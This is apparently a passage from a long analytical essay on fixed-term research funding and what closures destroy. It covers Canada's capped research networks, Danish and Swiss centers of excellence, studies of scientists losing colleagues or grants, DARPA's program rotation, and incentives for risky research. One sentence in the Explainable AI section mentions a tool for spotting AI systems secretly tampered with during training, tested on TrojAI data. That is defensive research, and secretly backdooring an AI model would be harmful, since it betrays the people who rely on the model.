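The 14-year cap had different effects on two of the four networks that the program chose in March 2001. AUTO21, the car research network, had the program's largest award in 2004–05, at C$5.2 million, and involved 177 researchers and 80 companies. It closed at the end of its term. The Stem Cell Network reached its limit at about the same time, but it went directly to the government and received C$12 million in the 2016 budget. The 2017 budget added C$6 million for one more year, more than the C$4.8 million the program had paid it in 2004–05.

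No reviewer compared the two networks. The government may have been right to prefer stem cells, but AUTO21 had no chance to argue otherwise. The extra money gave the stem cell network little security. Silva reports that two stem cell researchers, Janet Rossant and Michael Rudnicki, wrote that "stable, predictable funding" was critical and, in the same article, welcomed the one-year award as encouraging.

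Advice from the federal panel behind the Naylor report helped open the 2017 competition to former networks, but the panel had wanted only those with a basic research mission to be eligible. The program let all former networks enter. The panel also thought the program suited the social sciences and humanities poorly, and wanted some new, smaller networks for them.

The competition offered C$75 million over five years, with an option to renew. Because 40 percent was meant for new networks, about C$9 million a year remained for old ones. That was too little to fund two networks at the Stem Cell Network's latest rate of C$6 million a year. Silva listed eight networks that had recently reached the cap or soon would. Braithwaite of ArcticNet was still encouraged that the network could now renew every five years for as long as it stayed relevant.

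That hope lasted about a year. The 2018 federal budget called for a simpler set of research programs, and the program began to close that December. According to the Networks of Centres of Excellence, winners of the competition then under way would get non-renewable grants of up to five years. The first competition without a cap was therefore also the last open to new networks. The program's replacement, the New Frontiers in Research Fund, was to have C$275 million over five years and C$65 million a year after that. It was open to individual researchers as well as networks, and favored international, interdisciplinary and risky work.

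The program held one more renewal competition for existing networks, and five of them received C$80.7 million, according to Networks of Centres of Excellence's *Last cohort of renewed funding for NCE Program networks*. When BioCanRx started in 2015, it expected and planned for 15 years of funding, but that was a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum. Its scientific director, John Bell, called it "disappointing to be cut off at the knees", The Scientist reported.

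ArcticNet, BioCanRx and the Stem Cell Network later won awards from the Strategic Science Fund, another federal program, which supports independent research organizations. None of the three had found a way to operate without federal money. They survived because the government created a new source of funding after closing the old one, and no network could have included that in its transition plan.

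### Why most American centers lasted and most networks did not

Of the five networks that reached the cap in 2005, three had closed by 2006 and the protein engineering network had little left besides its conference, leaving the genetics network as the only plausible survivor. Among the earliest Engineering Research Centers to finish their terms, 65 percent were still running in 2010. If each of the five capped networks had had the same chance of surviving, the probability that at most one survived would be only about 5 percent.

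Some of the gap may come from bias in the accounts, since Canadian network leaders were campaigning against the cap and had as much reason to stress their losses as American directors had to stress their successes. But bias would not change the fact that some networks closed their offices.

The networks depended more on their founding program than Engineering Research Centers did, so they stood to lose a larger share of their funding when its support ended. The NCE program supplied about 67 percent of all the cash that networks received in 2004–05, while NSF supplied about 41 percent of the average center's funding in 2009.

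Funding also ended much more suddenly in Canada than in the United States, where NSF cut a center's support in steps over its last two years. In their last full year, the five capped networks still received between 80 and 90 percent of their long-run average. Each could then receive a transition grant of at most C$250,000 a year for two years. In the networks that Circum Network studied, administration took about 13 percent of the budget, or about C$450,000 a year for a network of average size. The transition grant would have covered little more than half of that, with nothing left for research.

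Planning seems to have mattered less. NSF required a business plan by a center's sixth year, while the Canadian program required none. But the capped networks had years of notice, and most tried hard to find other money. They still ended up not much better off than the eight that had lost their funding by surprise, apparently because they had nobody to present a plan to.

Most Engineering Research Centers belonged to a single university, which had a reason to keep them going. A Canadian network's scientists were spread across dozens of institutions, with a handful at each, and no university had much reason to pay for an office that coordinated professors at all the others. In 2004–05 universities gave the 21 networks C$2.8 million in cash, an average of about C$134,000 each. A typical researcher got only a small part of his or her money from the NCE program, so scientists could leave fairly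 easily. This made closure easier for them to bear, but it also made it harder for the network to prevent.

The pieces that survived fit this explanation, since in each case one organization took on a piece it could use. Part of the space network went into the Canadian Space Agency. The pulp and paper industry's research institute supplied PAPIER's infrastructure, and Precarn kept the robotics network's grant scheme. McGill hosted the photonics network that grew out of the telecommunications one. The American center that lost its NSF money in 2006 and did well afterward also fits the explanation, since it had shrunk from three universities to one.

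If the missing host was the main problem, a funder could have kept some of what the networks had built without paying for whole networks. Some of the network officials Rank consulted thought that C$20,000 to C$30,000 a year would keep a closed network's leading scientists meeting. Others saw no point in meetings without research money, though the members who stayed in touch after the early closures evidently found it worthwhile. Funding meetings for all five capped networks would have cost at most C$150,000 a year, less than 1 percent of what the program had been paying them.

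## Whether groups decline with age, and what a closure destroys or makes room for

A fixed end date does least harm when a group was already declining and its people do just as well elsewhere. The histories of Canada's networks and NSF's centers are weak evidence on both points because they rely so heavily on directors' accounts of their own groups. The best figures on decline come from Denmark. The most careful work on what a closure destroys or makes room for is about scientists who lost a colleague, a post or a grant for reasons largely outside their control.

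### Output over ten years

The Danish National Research Foundation, a public funder set up in 1991, pays for Centers of Excellence. It used to fund each center for five years, with the chance to apply for a final five. (The split is now six and four.) In *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) studied about 11,200 publications from 57 of these centers, up to 2011. The centers' citation score was 2.07, where 1 is the average for papers of the same field, year and type.

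Neither that score nor the share of highly cited papers rose or fell steadily as the centers aged.

| Year of grant | Centers with data | Share of papers in the most-cited tenth of their field | Highly cited papers per €1 million from the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 31% | 3.16 |
| 3 | 57 | 26% | 4.45 |
| 5 | 56 | 24% | 4.90 |
| 7 | 40 | 25% | 5.57 |
| 9 | 27 | 25% | 7.34 |
| 10 | 24 | 28% | 6.91 |

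The first-year share is probably misleading, because 16 centers had published nothing yet and much of the work the others published must have begun before they opened.

The last column, in which productivity more than doubles by year 9, counts only the foundation's money, and the centers were raising more and more from other funders. Among 20 centers with records, outside grants came to 11 percent of the five-year award in year 1 and 25 percent in year 7. The foundation paid out about 20 percent of the award each year, so total funding rose from roughly 31 to 45 percent of the award, or by nearly half. Over the same years, highly cited papers per euro of foundation money rose by three-quarters. Output per euro of total funding therefore rose by perhaps a fifth, and by less than a tenth if the count starts in year 2, when all 57 centers were publishing. These numbers are rough because the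 two sets of figures cover different centers, but productivity appears to have been fairly steady.

The largest centers may be an exception. In the quarter with the biggest grants, above about €1.5 million a year, citation scores were lower in years 8 to 10 than before, while scores in the second-smallest quarter rose. Bloch and colleagues suggest that large centers are harder to coordinate. The drop in the largest centers is weak evidence at most, because chance would produce one like it about one time in twelve and they tested several such comparisons.

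They also fitted a curve to the citation scores and found a peak at 6.7 years. This estimate is too weak to justify a seven-year cap. The data are compatible with there being no curve at all, and on the published coefficients the decline between the peak and year 10 is less than a tenth of the average score.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this work the same people would have done without a center. One of the three researchers, Sinkjær, worked at the foundation. Centers that ended after five years also drop out of the later rows, which would make the older centers look better if the foundation had closed the weakest. This doesn't seem to explain the result, though, because the 24 centers with all ten years of data show the same pattern. In a Japanese study with a control group, which Bloch and colleagues discuss, joining a center raised citation counts in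 three of eight fields and lowered them in mathematics and physics.

The Danish data give no reason to think that centers have declined by year 10, when NSF funding ends. They don't cover years 11 to 15, the range in which Canada set its caps.

### Capped programs in Norway and Switzerland

Other countries have adopted similar limits, and their evaluations are mostly favorable. Norway's first 13 Centres of Excellence opened in 2002 and reached their full term in 2012, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Ten years of excellence*. In the Council's *SFF Evaluation* (2020), an international committee credited the scheme's "consistent, significant and long-term support" with great achievements. This praise is for ten years of steady funding and is not evidence that year 10 was the right time to stop.

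Switzerland's scheme is more interesting because it regulates what a center leaves behind. Its National Centres of Competence in Research (NCCRs) receive money for up to 12 years, and the scheme had supported 42 centers in five rounds since 1999, according to Research Professional News' *Study finds need to encourage broader range of applicants and increase transparency*. A federal ordinance requires each center to build structures meant to last. These are mainly new professorships, but also posts for junior group leaders, permanent management posts and shared infrastructure, according to *NCCR structural measures* from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which assesses the applications. In effect, the rule secures a host while the center is still funded, which Canada's networks lacked.

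Switzerland's model of fixed-term research centers, the NCCRs, seems to work, at least on paper. The SNSF reports that in 2015 a Swiss advisory council rated the structural impact of the first 14 centers very highly. Five centers in the humanities and social sciences ended in 2017 after 12 years, leaving behind professorships, chairs and institutes, according to the SNSF's *Productive humanities and social sciences networks* (2017). Eight more, which had received 345.1 million francs in total, have since reached the end of their term (the SNSF's *Conclusion, but not the end*). The government evidently likes the model, because it planned to start six new centers in spring 2026 (Mader, *NCCRs are a key instrument for strengthening cutting-edge research in Switzerland*, 2026).

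Most of these accounts come from the funder, though, and a new professorship is a net gain only if the university would not have hired somebody equally good in another subject. In *Do Centers of Excellence create lasting value for posterity?* (2023), the Danish National Research Foundation admitted that it normally followed grant holders only while their centers were running and knew little about long-term outcomes.

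### What scientists lose

When a center closes, most of its professors keep their jobs but see less of each other. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) measured the effect of losing one colleague. They identified 112 eminent American life scientists who had died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and tracked more than 5,000 of their co-authors. They compared them with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died, and weighted each paper by how often other researchers cite its journal.

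After the star scientist's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 percent, or by 5 percent not counting papers written with the star. The fall became clear after three or four years and did not reverse. Most of the co-authors had not been working with the star at the time. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last of them nine years earlier. Being at the same institution made no difference, but the coefficients imply a fall of about 17 percent for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and 6 percent for the rest.

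This gives some support to the people who ran Canada's networks. Scientists in different cities who work on the same problem evidently benefit from one another, even when they rarely write together. But most co-authors still kept more than 90 percent of their output, and the death of a less eminent colleague would probably have reduced it less.

The co-authors were medical school professors, and more than half held their own grants. Technicians, students and postdocs are in a weaker position. The evidence on them comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard research grant lasts four or five years and can be renewed. About one renewal application in five succeeds, and more than a fifth of the successful ones are paid over 30 days late.

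Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, compared laboratories whose grants were renewed late with others whose renewals were prompt. Late-renewed laboratories with only one of these grants spent 52 percent less over 16 months, and 96 percent less in the worst month. Their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant ran out. In the first month of the gap they paid 87 percent fewer people, while laboratories with several grants paid 22 percent fewer and kept their total spending steady. The spending figures come from a small sample, with 72 late renewals among the single-grant laboratories.

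Tham found no effect on publications. He thought the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive, though they appear to rule out a lasting fall of more than about 3 percent. Judged by publications alone, these gaps would have seemed harmless.

Funding gaps harmed laboratory staff. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked the payrolls of NIH laboratories to American tax and census records. After a late renewal, people in single-grant laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40 percent that lasted at least five years. About half of these people had left the country, and they were 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. The likelihood of having no US job rose by 6 points for graduate students and postdocs, but did not rise for faculty or for staff of laboratories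 with several grants. Staff of single-grant laboratories who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than their peers, which suggests that many had moved to jobs that suited them less well.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician, unsure of the funding, had taken another job before the money was secured. Staff apparently leave because they don't know whether the money is coming, so a bridging grant that arrives after the gap has opened is often too late.

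Taken at face value, these numbers put the salvage share for people fairly high, perhaps 0.8 or more, with the losses falling mainly on the young. In the inequality used to compare the three positions, a share that high would justify closing almost any group if employing the salvaged people cost nothing. The numbers also don't include anything a group owns jointly, such as its routines.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing people with those of losing buildings and equipment at German universities, where the Nazi government dismissed many scientists and Allied bombers later destroyed many buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not last. Losing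 star scientists did far more damage than losing others, because stars attract other good scientists.

This is strong evidence that a group's people are harder to replace than its buildings. It is weaker evidence about what can be salvaged from a closure, because Waldinger measured departments, so his figures count a dismissed scientist who kept working in Britain or America as a complete loss. Equipment may also matter more now, since German chemistry departments of the 1930s had nothing comparable to ArcticNet's icebreaker.

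### Who moves in

Defenders of the cap care more about the people who never got a chance than about those who leave. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for such people in the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used software that groups articles by topic to define small subfields around each of these stars' recent papers, then matched them with similar subfields whose stars had lived. They excluded the stars' own papers when counting the papers in each subfield.

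Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The rise added more papers than the fall removed, because collaborators had been writing only about 11 percent of the papers. Total output in the subfield rose by about 5 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The new papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They drew on more recent work and mostly did not build on the star's. Their writers were largely outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. These outsiders published no more in total than before but had moved from other topics, so the subfield gained a new direction while the fields they left lost some research.

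Few of the 452 stars could have used a formal role to block rivals, since only three had recently sat on an NIH funding panel and another three had edited a journal. The growth came mostly in the fields of the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge them. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or held much of the field's money, though not all of these differences were statistically reliable.

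This complicates open recompetition. If good outsiders avoid a field with a famous incumbent, they won't apply, and the incumbent will win against weak applicants. A hard cap avoids this problem because everyone knows the incumbent can't apply. It is less clear how far this concern applies to centers. Newcomers do enter NSF's Materials competition, so famous old centers don't deter everyone.

However, the fields that gained most after a star's death were those whose leader had been losing momentum in the last years of life. So some leaders do decline, and their fields benefit when they are gone. A reviewer could look for that decline directly.

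The newcomers' work kept growing for at least five years after the death, so a field changes slowly. A new center can reach full strength faster. The Danish centers had the equivalent of 13 full-time scientists in their first year, 25 in their second and 30 in their fourth. Their total shortfall was less than one year of work at full strength. That is near the low end, because these centers started with about seven senior faculty each and the foundation chose leaders who were already among the best in the country. The one or two years that Rank found in Canada is probably more typical.

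Newcomers also need someone to hire them. Between April and October 2025 the NIH paid Harvard nothing, according to Science News' *Funding chaos may unravel decades of biomedical research*. Sean Eddy, a 60-year-old computational biologist there, lost his team and estimated that this had set him back a decade. "For someone of my career stage, this is probably not recoverable," he said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026). He did not expect the laboratory to return even if the money did, KRCU (2026) reported. He would like a younger scientist to take over the space and continue the work, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

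### How far these events resemble a planned closure

None of these shocks is a sunset clause.

| Event | What scientists lost | What they kept | How a planned closure differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a star | One colleague, permanently | Their own jobs and grants | The colleague is alive and can still collaborate |
| Dismissal | Their posts | In many cases, a career abroad | Professors usually keep their posts |
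| Bombing | Buildings and equipment | Their colleagues | The funder can arrange who takes the equipment |
| Late renewal | Several months' pay | A grant that does arrive in the end | Staff have years of notice, but the money never comes back |

Closure should damage relationships less than a death does, since the members can still telephone each other. The 5 to 8 percent is therefore probably a high estimate of the loss from no longer having easy contact with any one colleague. But a closing network weakens dozens of these ties at once, and nobody has measured whether the losses add up.

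Closing a center should also open the field to outsiders less than its director's death would, because the director can keep publishing and outsiders may still prefer not to challenge them. The effect would be weaker still if the best people in an expiring network formed a new one, as Saint-Vil advises. The closure does free up money, but the funder can spend it in a different field.

For staff, the late renewals probably understate the harm of a closure, because those laboratories got their grants back. They may also overstate it, because nobody had warned the staff. The deaths are a rough test of what warning does, at least for newcomers. Of the 452 stars, 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly. A dying scientist has time to choose successors and hand the field over to close colleagues, and a center director with a known end date could do the same. Outsiders' papers rose steadily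 in both cases, so advance notice did not let close colleagues keep outsiders out of the field.

Advance notice seems to help technicians and postdocs less. In the NIH data, the staff who were unharmed were those whose laboratory already had a second grant when the first lapsed. The same pattern fits Cambridge's MRC units, which had years of warning but no second funder.

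## Whether knowledge outlasts short programs and rotating staff: DARPA

DARPA limits how long its programs run and how long its program managers stay. If short funding causes knowledge to be lost, the loss should be easy to find there.

### How a program begins and ends

Ranka, who managed programs at the agency from 2008 to 2013, describes the whole cycle in *DARPA*. New program managers usually arrive with an idea. DARPA hires them because it likes the idea and trusts their expertise, but it approves the program separately, which can take a few weeks or a few years. In the meantime, managers often pay for "seedlings", small, quick studies that give some evidence the idea might work. To win approval, they have to answer questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. They must explain without jargon what the program is trying to do, and say how people do it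 today, who would care if it succeeded, and what its "mid-term and final 'exams'" will be.

Once the director approves, the manager controls the program's budget and spends about a month writing a public call for proposals. Companies and universities have 45 to 60 days to reply. The manager and a team of government experts spend two months choosing among the proposals, and the contracts take another three months. Ranka puts the total at about six months, though the steps add up to nearly eight.

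Managers usually want several teams trying different approaches, and they hold each team to targets set at the start of the program. DARPA's leaders review the results and can add money, change the plan or stop the work. According to DARPA, when they stop a program, they reduce the contract to the work already done plus a final report.

Ranka says programs typically run for four to six years and managers stay for three to five. If a manager stays four years and wins approval six months after arriving, the teams start work in month 14, so even a four-year program runs for more than a year after its manager leaves. A successor has to finish it, although Ranka says managers don't typically come to DARPA to run other people's programs.

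### What the agency chooses to forget

Between a fifth and a quarter of DARPA's managers leave every year. Unlike most organizations, DARPA worries more about keeping what those people knew than about losing it, because some of it is wrong or out of date. Long-serving staff may cite an old failure as proof that something can't work, when new tools have since made it possible. DARPA's main example is stealth aircraft. Air forces had long wanted planes that radar could barely detect, and in the 1970s better radar-absorbing materials and NASA's computerized flight controls allowed engineers to build and fly them.

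The history of that program suggests that ignorance contributed little to its success, though. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*, trace the idea to Chuck Myers, who directed air warfare programs elsewhere in the Pentagon. DARPA gave the job to Ken Perko, a recent recruit from the Air Force, where he had worked on making drones hard to detect. Lockheed won the contract for the prototype partly because its secret projects division had a record of finishing difficult aircraft on schedule. All of them brought years of experience gained outside DARPA. Rotation worked because the agency could get that experience, through hiring and contracts, from institutions that did not rotate their staff.

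Ranka's experience also counts against the agency's argument. Most of the ideas people brought to DARPA had come up repeatedly. An experienced manager knew they had fundamental flaws, but a newcomer would have to ask somebody.

The critics are more concerned with what happens to a program after its manager leaves. Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson (2001) concluded in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a Potomac Institute study for DARPA, that high turnover made it harder to get the agency's results to the armed forces. Incoming managers took less interest in programs they had not started. Companies in one large DARPA project commonly complained that "the new guy was more interested in his start-up program". New managers from universities or industry also had to learn how the Pentagon worked, and some struggled to do so. DARPA's links to the armed forces were mostly its managers' personal contacts,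 so a military user could lose touch with the agency when one person left.

Richardson and colleagues describe SPEAKeasy, a radio that used software to do the work of several ordinary radios. It began at an Air Force laboratory, and DARPA took over the funding in 1993 with a five-year plan. The radio did better than expected in an Army exercise in April 1996. Six months later a new DARPA director stopped the program and took back the funding for its last 30 months. The Army said it had no funds, and the Air Force wanted a finished product, though its laboratory agreed to keep the work going at a low level. Then the DARPA manager happened to mention the radio to a Pentagon official at a retirement ceremony. The official set up a working group, and by the end of 1997 the Pentagon had made the technology the basis of a radio system for all the services.

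The good outcome depended on a manager who was still in the job and went to the right party. Even so, Richardson and colleagues thought rotation was right for DARPA. They advised the agency to match each manager's term to the expected length of the programs, to reward people for looking after programs they inherited, and sometimes to keep promoting a good result after its program closed.

### How many programs pass on their results

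DARPA calls it "transition" when a military service adopts what a program has produced, sometimes through a company. The transition rate should show how much knowledge survives, but there is no agreed figure. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to measure the rate but could not. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) attributes this to inconsistencies in how DARPA defined and assessed its results.

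| Who counted | Which programs | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | 18 that DARPA began in 1991 | A product in a military system in use or in major development | 67% |
| Ranka | DARPA programs in general | The program met its goals and users took up the result | 5–10% |
| GAO, 2015 | 150 that DARPA completed in 2010–14 | DARPA's definitions varied | No reliable figure |
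| GAO, 2013 | Defense Department programs that exist to pass technology on | The programs' own reports | Over 70% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the first two rows. Ranka gave a manager's rough impression of how many programs succeed completely, while Richardson and colleagues counted a program as a success if even one component found a use. Nine of their 18 programs were also unusually easy cases, because DARPA had set them up to put a technology into service or to share costs with industry. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine.

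Gaps in an early list of successes from the 1991 study are better evidence about institutional memory than the success rates. Before tracing those programs one by one, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of DARPA's successes in the 1990s from more than 25 documents, interviews and the agency's own records. The list contained only half of the 12 successes they later found. They suspected DARPA might have a reason for counting its successes badly, since Congress had misread such numbers before.

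GAO also looked closely at ten randomly chosen programs. The two factors that mattered most to whether a result found a user were demand from the military or companies and a link to a research area in which DARPA had kept up its interest. The second factor is in tension with the pride DARPA takes in starting afresh.

DARPA also mostly stayed out of the Defense Department's schemes for passing on technology, saying their requirements were hard to meet before its programs ended. GAO recommended regular reviews of each program's transition plans, more training for managers, and wider release of technical data. The department refused to order any of these steps, saying DARPA was already tailoring its training to managers' short tenure. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

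### Speech recognition and the shared test

Speech research is a better test of whether knowledge lasts, because DARPA has funded it through one short program after another. Its Speech Understanding Research program ended in the mid-1970s, and the agency funded no such research for the next ten years. It resumed around 1986 with a program on recognizing speech read aloud on a limited range of subjects.

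Charles Wayne, who restarted the funding, built the new work around measurement. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that no other sort of program could have won money in America at the time. DARPA's approach became known as the common task method. Several teams worked on the same problem with the same data, and a neutral body, often the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the permanent US standards agency, scored their systems by rules known in advance. The teams then met at a workshop, where each had to explain what it had changed and how much difference that made, so that the others could copy whatever worked.

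NIST's tests reduced how much a program manager had to remember. When DARPA began a program called EARS in the early 2000s, the tests put the word error rate for telephone conversations at 25 to 30 percent, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. DARPA wanted to cut the rate by a factor of five within five years. A new manager could see from the results how accurate the technology was, and from the next test whether it had improved.

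The data also needed a permanent home. At the start of the 1990s, people who had made large collections of recordings or text mostly kept them or shared them unevenly, and even the biggest companies could not easily afford enough data. DARPA held an open competition to choose an organization to collect and distribute such data, and the University of Pennsylvania won. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened there in 1992 on a five-year grant and was required to become self-supporting. Its members pay an annual fee and get lasting access to everything it releases that year.

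Thirty years later, the consortium's catalog held more than 900 data sets in 107 languages and dialects, and 91 research programs had used or helped to create them (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). The consortium had raised its standard fee only once. After inflation, members were paying 63 percent of the 1992 price and getting about twice as many new data sets a year as in the early days. Cieri and colleagues all work at the consortium, but anyone can check the size of its catalog.

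Canada's networks mostly failed to become self-sufficient. The consortium probably succeeded because it sells data that many members want and that each would pay far more to collect alone. An office that coordinates professors has no such product. The consortium still receives government money too. Since 1995 it has also collected data for research programs, many of them DARPA's, and NSF supports one of its newer projects. The fees help keep the archive open between programs, which no single program has much reason to pay for.

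The shared tests also created large research communities across organizations and countries, according to Liberman (2018) in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*. Some researchers took part without DARPA funding because they could use the same data and compare their results. A center's relationships usually weaken when its budget ends, but these depended on a test and a regular workshop, which cost far less than a center.

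Speech research is weaker evidence for short funding than it first appears. Liberman and Wayne wrote their own history of it for *AI Magazine* (Vol. 41, No. 2, 2020). The summary in *Interactive AI Magazine* credits strong multiyear funding as well as the tests, along with larger data sets and faster computers, which would have arrived whatever DARPA did. Each program was short, but from 1986 DARPA kept returning to the field for more than three decades, so a researcher who did well in one program could reasonably expect another.

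### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, left less behind. It tried to make AI systems explain their decisions in a way that users, such as intelligence analysts, could understand and judge. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers before it called for proposals in August 2016. It chose 11 teams to build the systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator.

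David Gunning created the program and left it at its midpoint in 2019. Matt Turek, who had come to DARPA from a software company the year before, took over and ran it to the end. Because the two overlapped at the agency, the handover was smoother than those the companies in the 2001 study described. DARPA makes everyone leave but can hire them again, and Gunning was a manager there three times. This suggests that the agency keeps some knowledge that the turnover figures don't capture.

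The original plan resembled the speech programs. In the last 30 months, every team was to test its system on one of two common problems set by the evaluator. The managers changed the plan because they thought they would learn more from many approaches to many kinds of problem. Each team instead ran its own experiments with users, and the Naval Research Laboratory's group devised a way to score the design of those experiments. About 12,700 people took part, 1,900 of them supervised and the rest unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

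According to Turek's summary of the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse.

DARPA had expected explanation to reduce accuracy somewhat, but a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, improved accuracy by using methods developed for explanation to correct a system's first guesses. Accuracy at distinguishing similar birds rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent, with smaller gains for dogs and aircraft. DARPA had also wanted the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a working computer model. That proved too hard, but the team's descriptions of how people understand explanations helped the other teams design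 their experiments.

When the program ended, DARPA put its code, papers and reports into a public toolkit. The program's managers concluded that no universal solution existed and that the field still needed well-established measures of whether an explanation works. They also believed that the program had stimulated research well beyond its own teams. That is plausible, but other researchers were already publishing methods by 2015 and interest in AI was rising generally, so much of this outside work would probably have happened anyway.

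Dropping the common problems may have been the right choice, since an explanation that suits a doctor may not suit a patient, and a single score would have hidden that difference. But it left later researchers without a shared result to improve on. They inherited methods and advice, and have to judge how comparable different teams' experiments are.

One piece of the work did connect to a lasting test. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps people spot AI systems that someone secretly tampered with during training. The team applied it to data from TrojAI, a program run by the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, with a public site at NIST. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors. Anyone who builds a new detector can test it on the same kind of data, even after the managers of both programs have left.

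The toolkit is more fragile than the Linguistic Data Consortium, because code stops working unless somebody updates it. By July 2021 Turek was already presenting on another subject, how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer.

### When DARPA was the main funder

Short programs seem to do little harm when the research teams have other, steadier money and somebody permanent keeps the data and the tests. The stealth program suggests that a public archive is not always necessary. Only about a dozen people in the government knew about the prototype, but the Air Force, which was the user of the research, took over both the knowledge and the work. After the prototype flew successfully in 1977, the Air Force started a program to build a working version, and it received the first F-117A in 1981.

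It is harder for knowledge to outlast a DARPA program without money from other sources. Heat-sensing cameras that work without refrigeration began in an Army laboratory, which spent about $50 million on them. Staff from that laboratory came to DARPA as managers in the late 1980s to continue the work. When the Cold War ended and military orders fell, companies became less willing to pay for research, so DARPA shared the cost of opening a civilian market. Companies sold about 3,000 of the devices in 1997, and Cadillac offered them on its 2000 models. DARPA's university materials laboratories also had outside money, because NSF took them over.

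Richardson and colleagues describe a program on diamond for cooling electronics that had nobody to take it over. The program cut the price of the material from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. But the armed forces would have had to redesign their existing equipment to use it, and overheating was not yet a serious enough problem to justify the expense. DARPA had no means of maintaining the technology until somebody needed it. By 2001 the technology probably still existed, but the United States had lost the market. Gio Wiederhold, a former manager, noted that one DARPA director had accepted that many results would have to wait to be used, but that nobody had arranged to preserve them.

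Someone later wrote about each of these programs. Cheney and Van Atta warn that the programs DARPA publicizes may differ systematically from the rest. A program whose knowledge vanished completely is also unlikely to have a written history.

The ten-year gap in speech funding is the closest case to a whole field losing DARPA's support. Cieri and colleagues describe American language technology in the mid-1980s as only beginning to wake from a long hibernation. Machine translation had gone through a similar gap earlier. In 1966 a committee of government advisers led by the engineer John Pierce reported that human translators could meet the demand, and machine translation research in the United States virtually stopped for more than a decade.

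Money for AI was still available in some places when the speech gap began, and Church, a graduate student in the late 1970s, remembers a boom. Speech recognition had a reputation problem because Pierce had also attacked it, in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. It is therefore hard to say how much of the damage came from DARPA's departure and how much from the doubts behind it. Other funders could also read Pierce's letter, so a field may lose its main funder and the likely replacements for the same reason.

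## Whether longer grants change what researchers attempt: European Research Council and Howard Hughes awards

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. He would have lost his funding without strong results by the renewal date, but he had them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

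Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and suspect that Capecchi's choice was unusual. If so, most scientists who depend on renewals choose problems where they can show progress by the next review.

### Tolerating early failure

Manso had already worked out in theory how a funder could address this. In his model, a researcher chooses between a familiar method and a new one that is more likely to fail at first but might turn out much better.

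Suppose a researcher has two funding terms and a familiar method that produces a good result in 60 percent of terms. A new method has a 45 percent chance of working in the first term. If it works, it will work again in the second, and if it fails, the researcher can go back to the familiar method. With both terms guaranteed, the new method is slightly better, yielding 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23 good results on average, compared with 1.2 for the familiar one. If the funder stops paying after a failed first term, the new method becomes the worse choice, yielding 0.90 compared with 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 for the familiar one.

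Manso concluded that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate failure early and reward success late. The late reward matters because a researcher who is never judged has less reason to work hard. The funder also has to commit in advance to continuing after early failure. Stopping may be the better choice once a first term has gone badly, and a researcher who expects this will not take the risk. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

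In Dewatripont and Maskin's main case, by contrast, the lender did best by promising to stop. A funder can make both promises if they cover different periods, by guaranteeing the early years whatever happens and being strict later.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American nonprofit, comes close to Manso's recommendation. It appoints biologists nominated by their universities, who keep their university posts and usually run groups of 10 to 25 people. The table compares its terms with those of NIH's standard grant during the period Azoulay and colleagues studied, and with those of the European Research Council's current grants.

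| | NIH standard grant | Howard Hughes appointment | European Research Council grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically three years | Usually five years | Up to five years for most types |
| What reviewers choose | A project | A person | A project, and a person able to carry it out |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Lenient | None; the researcher applies for a new grant |
| If the next application fails | Money stops | Two-year phase-down | The current grant runs to its end date |

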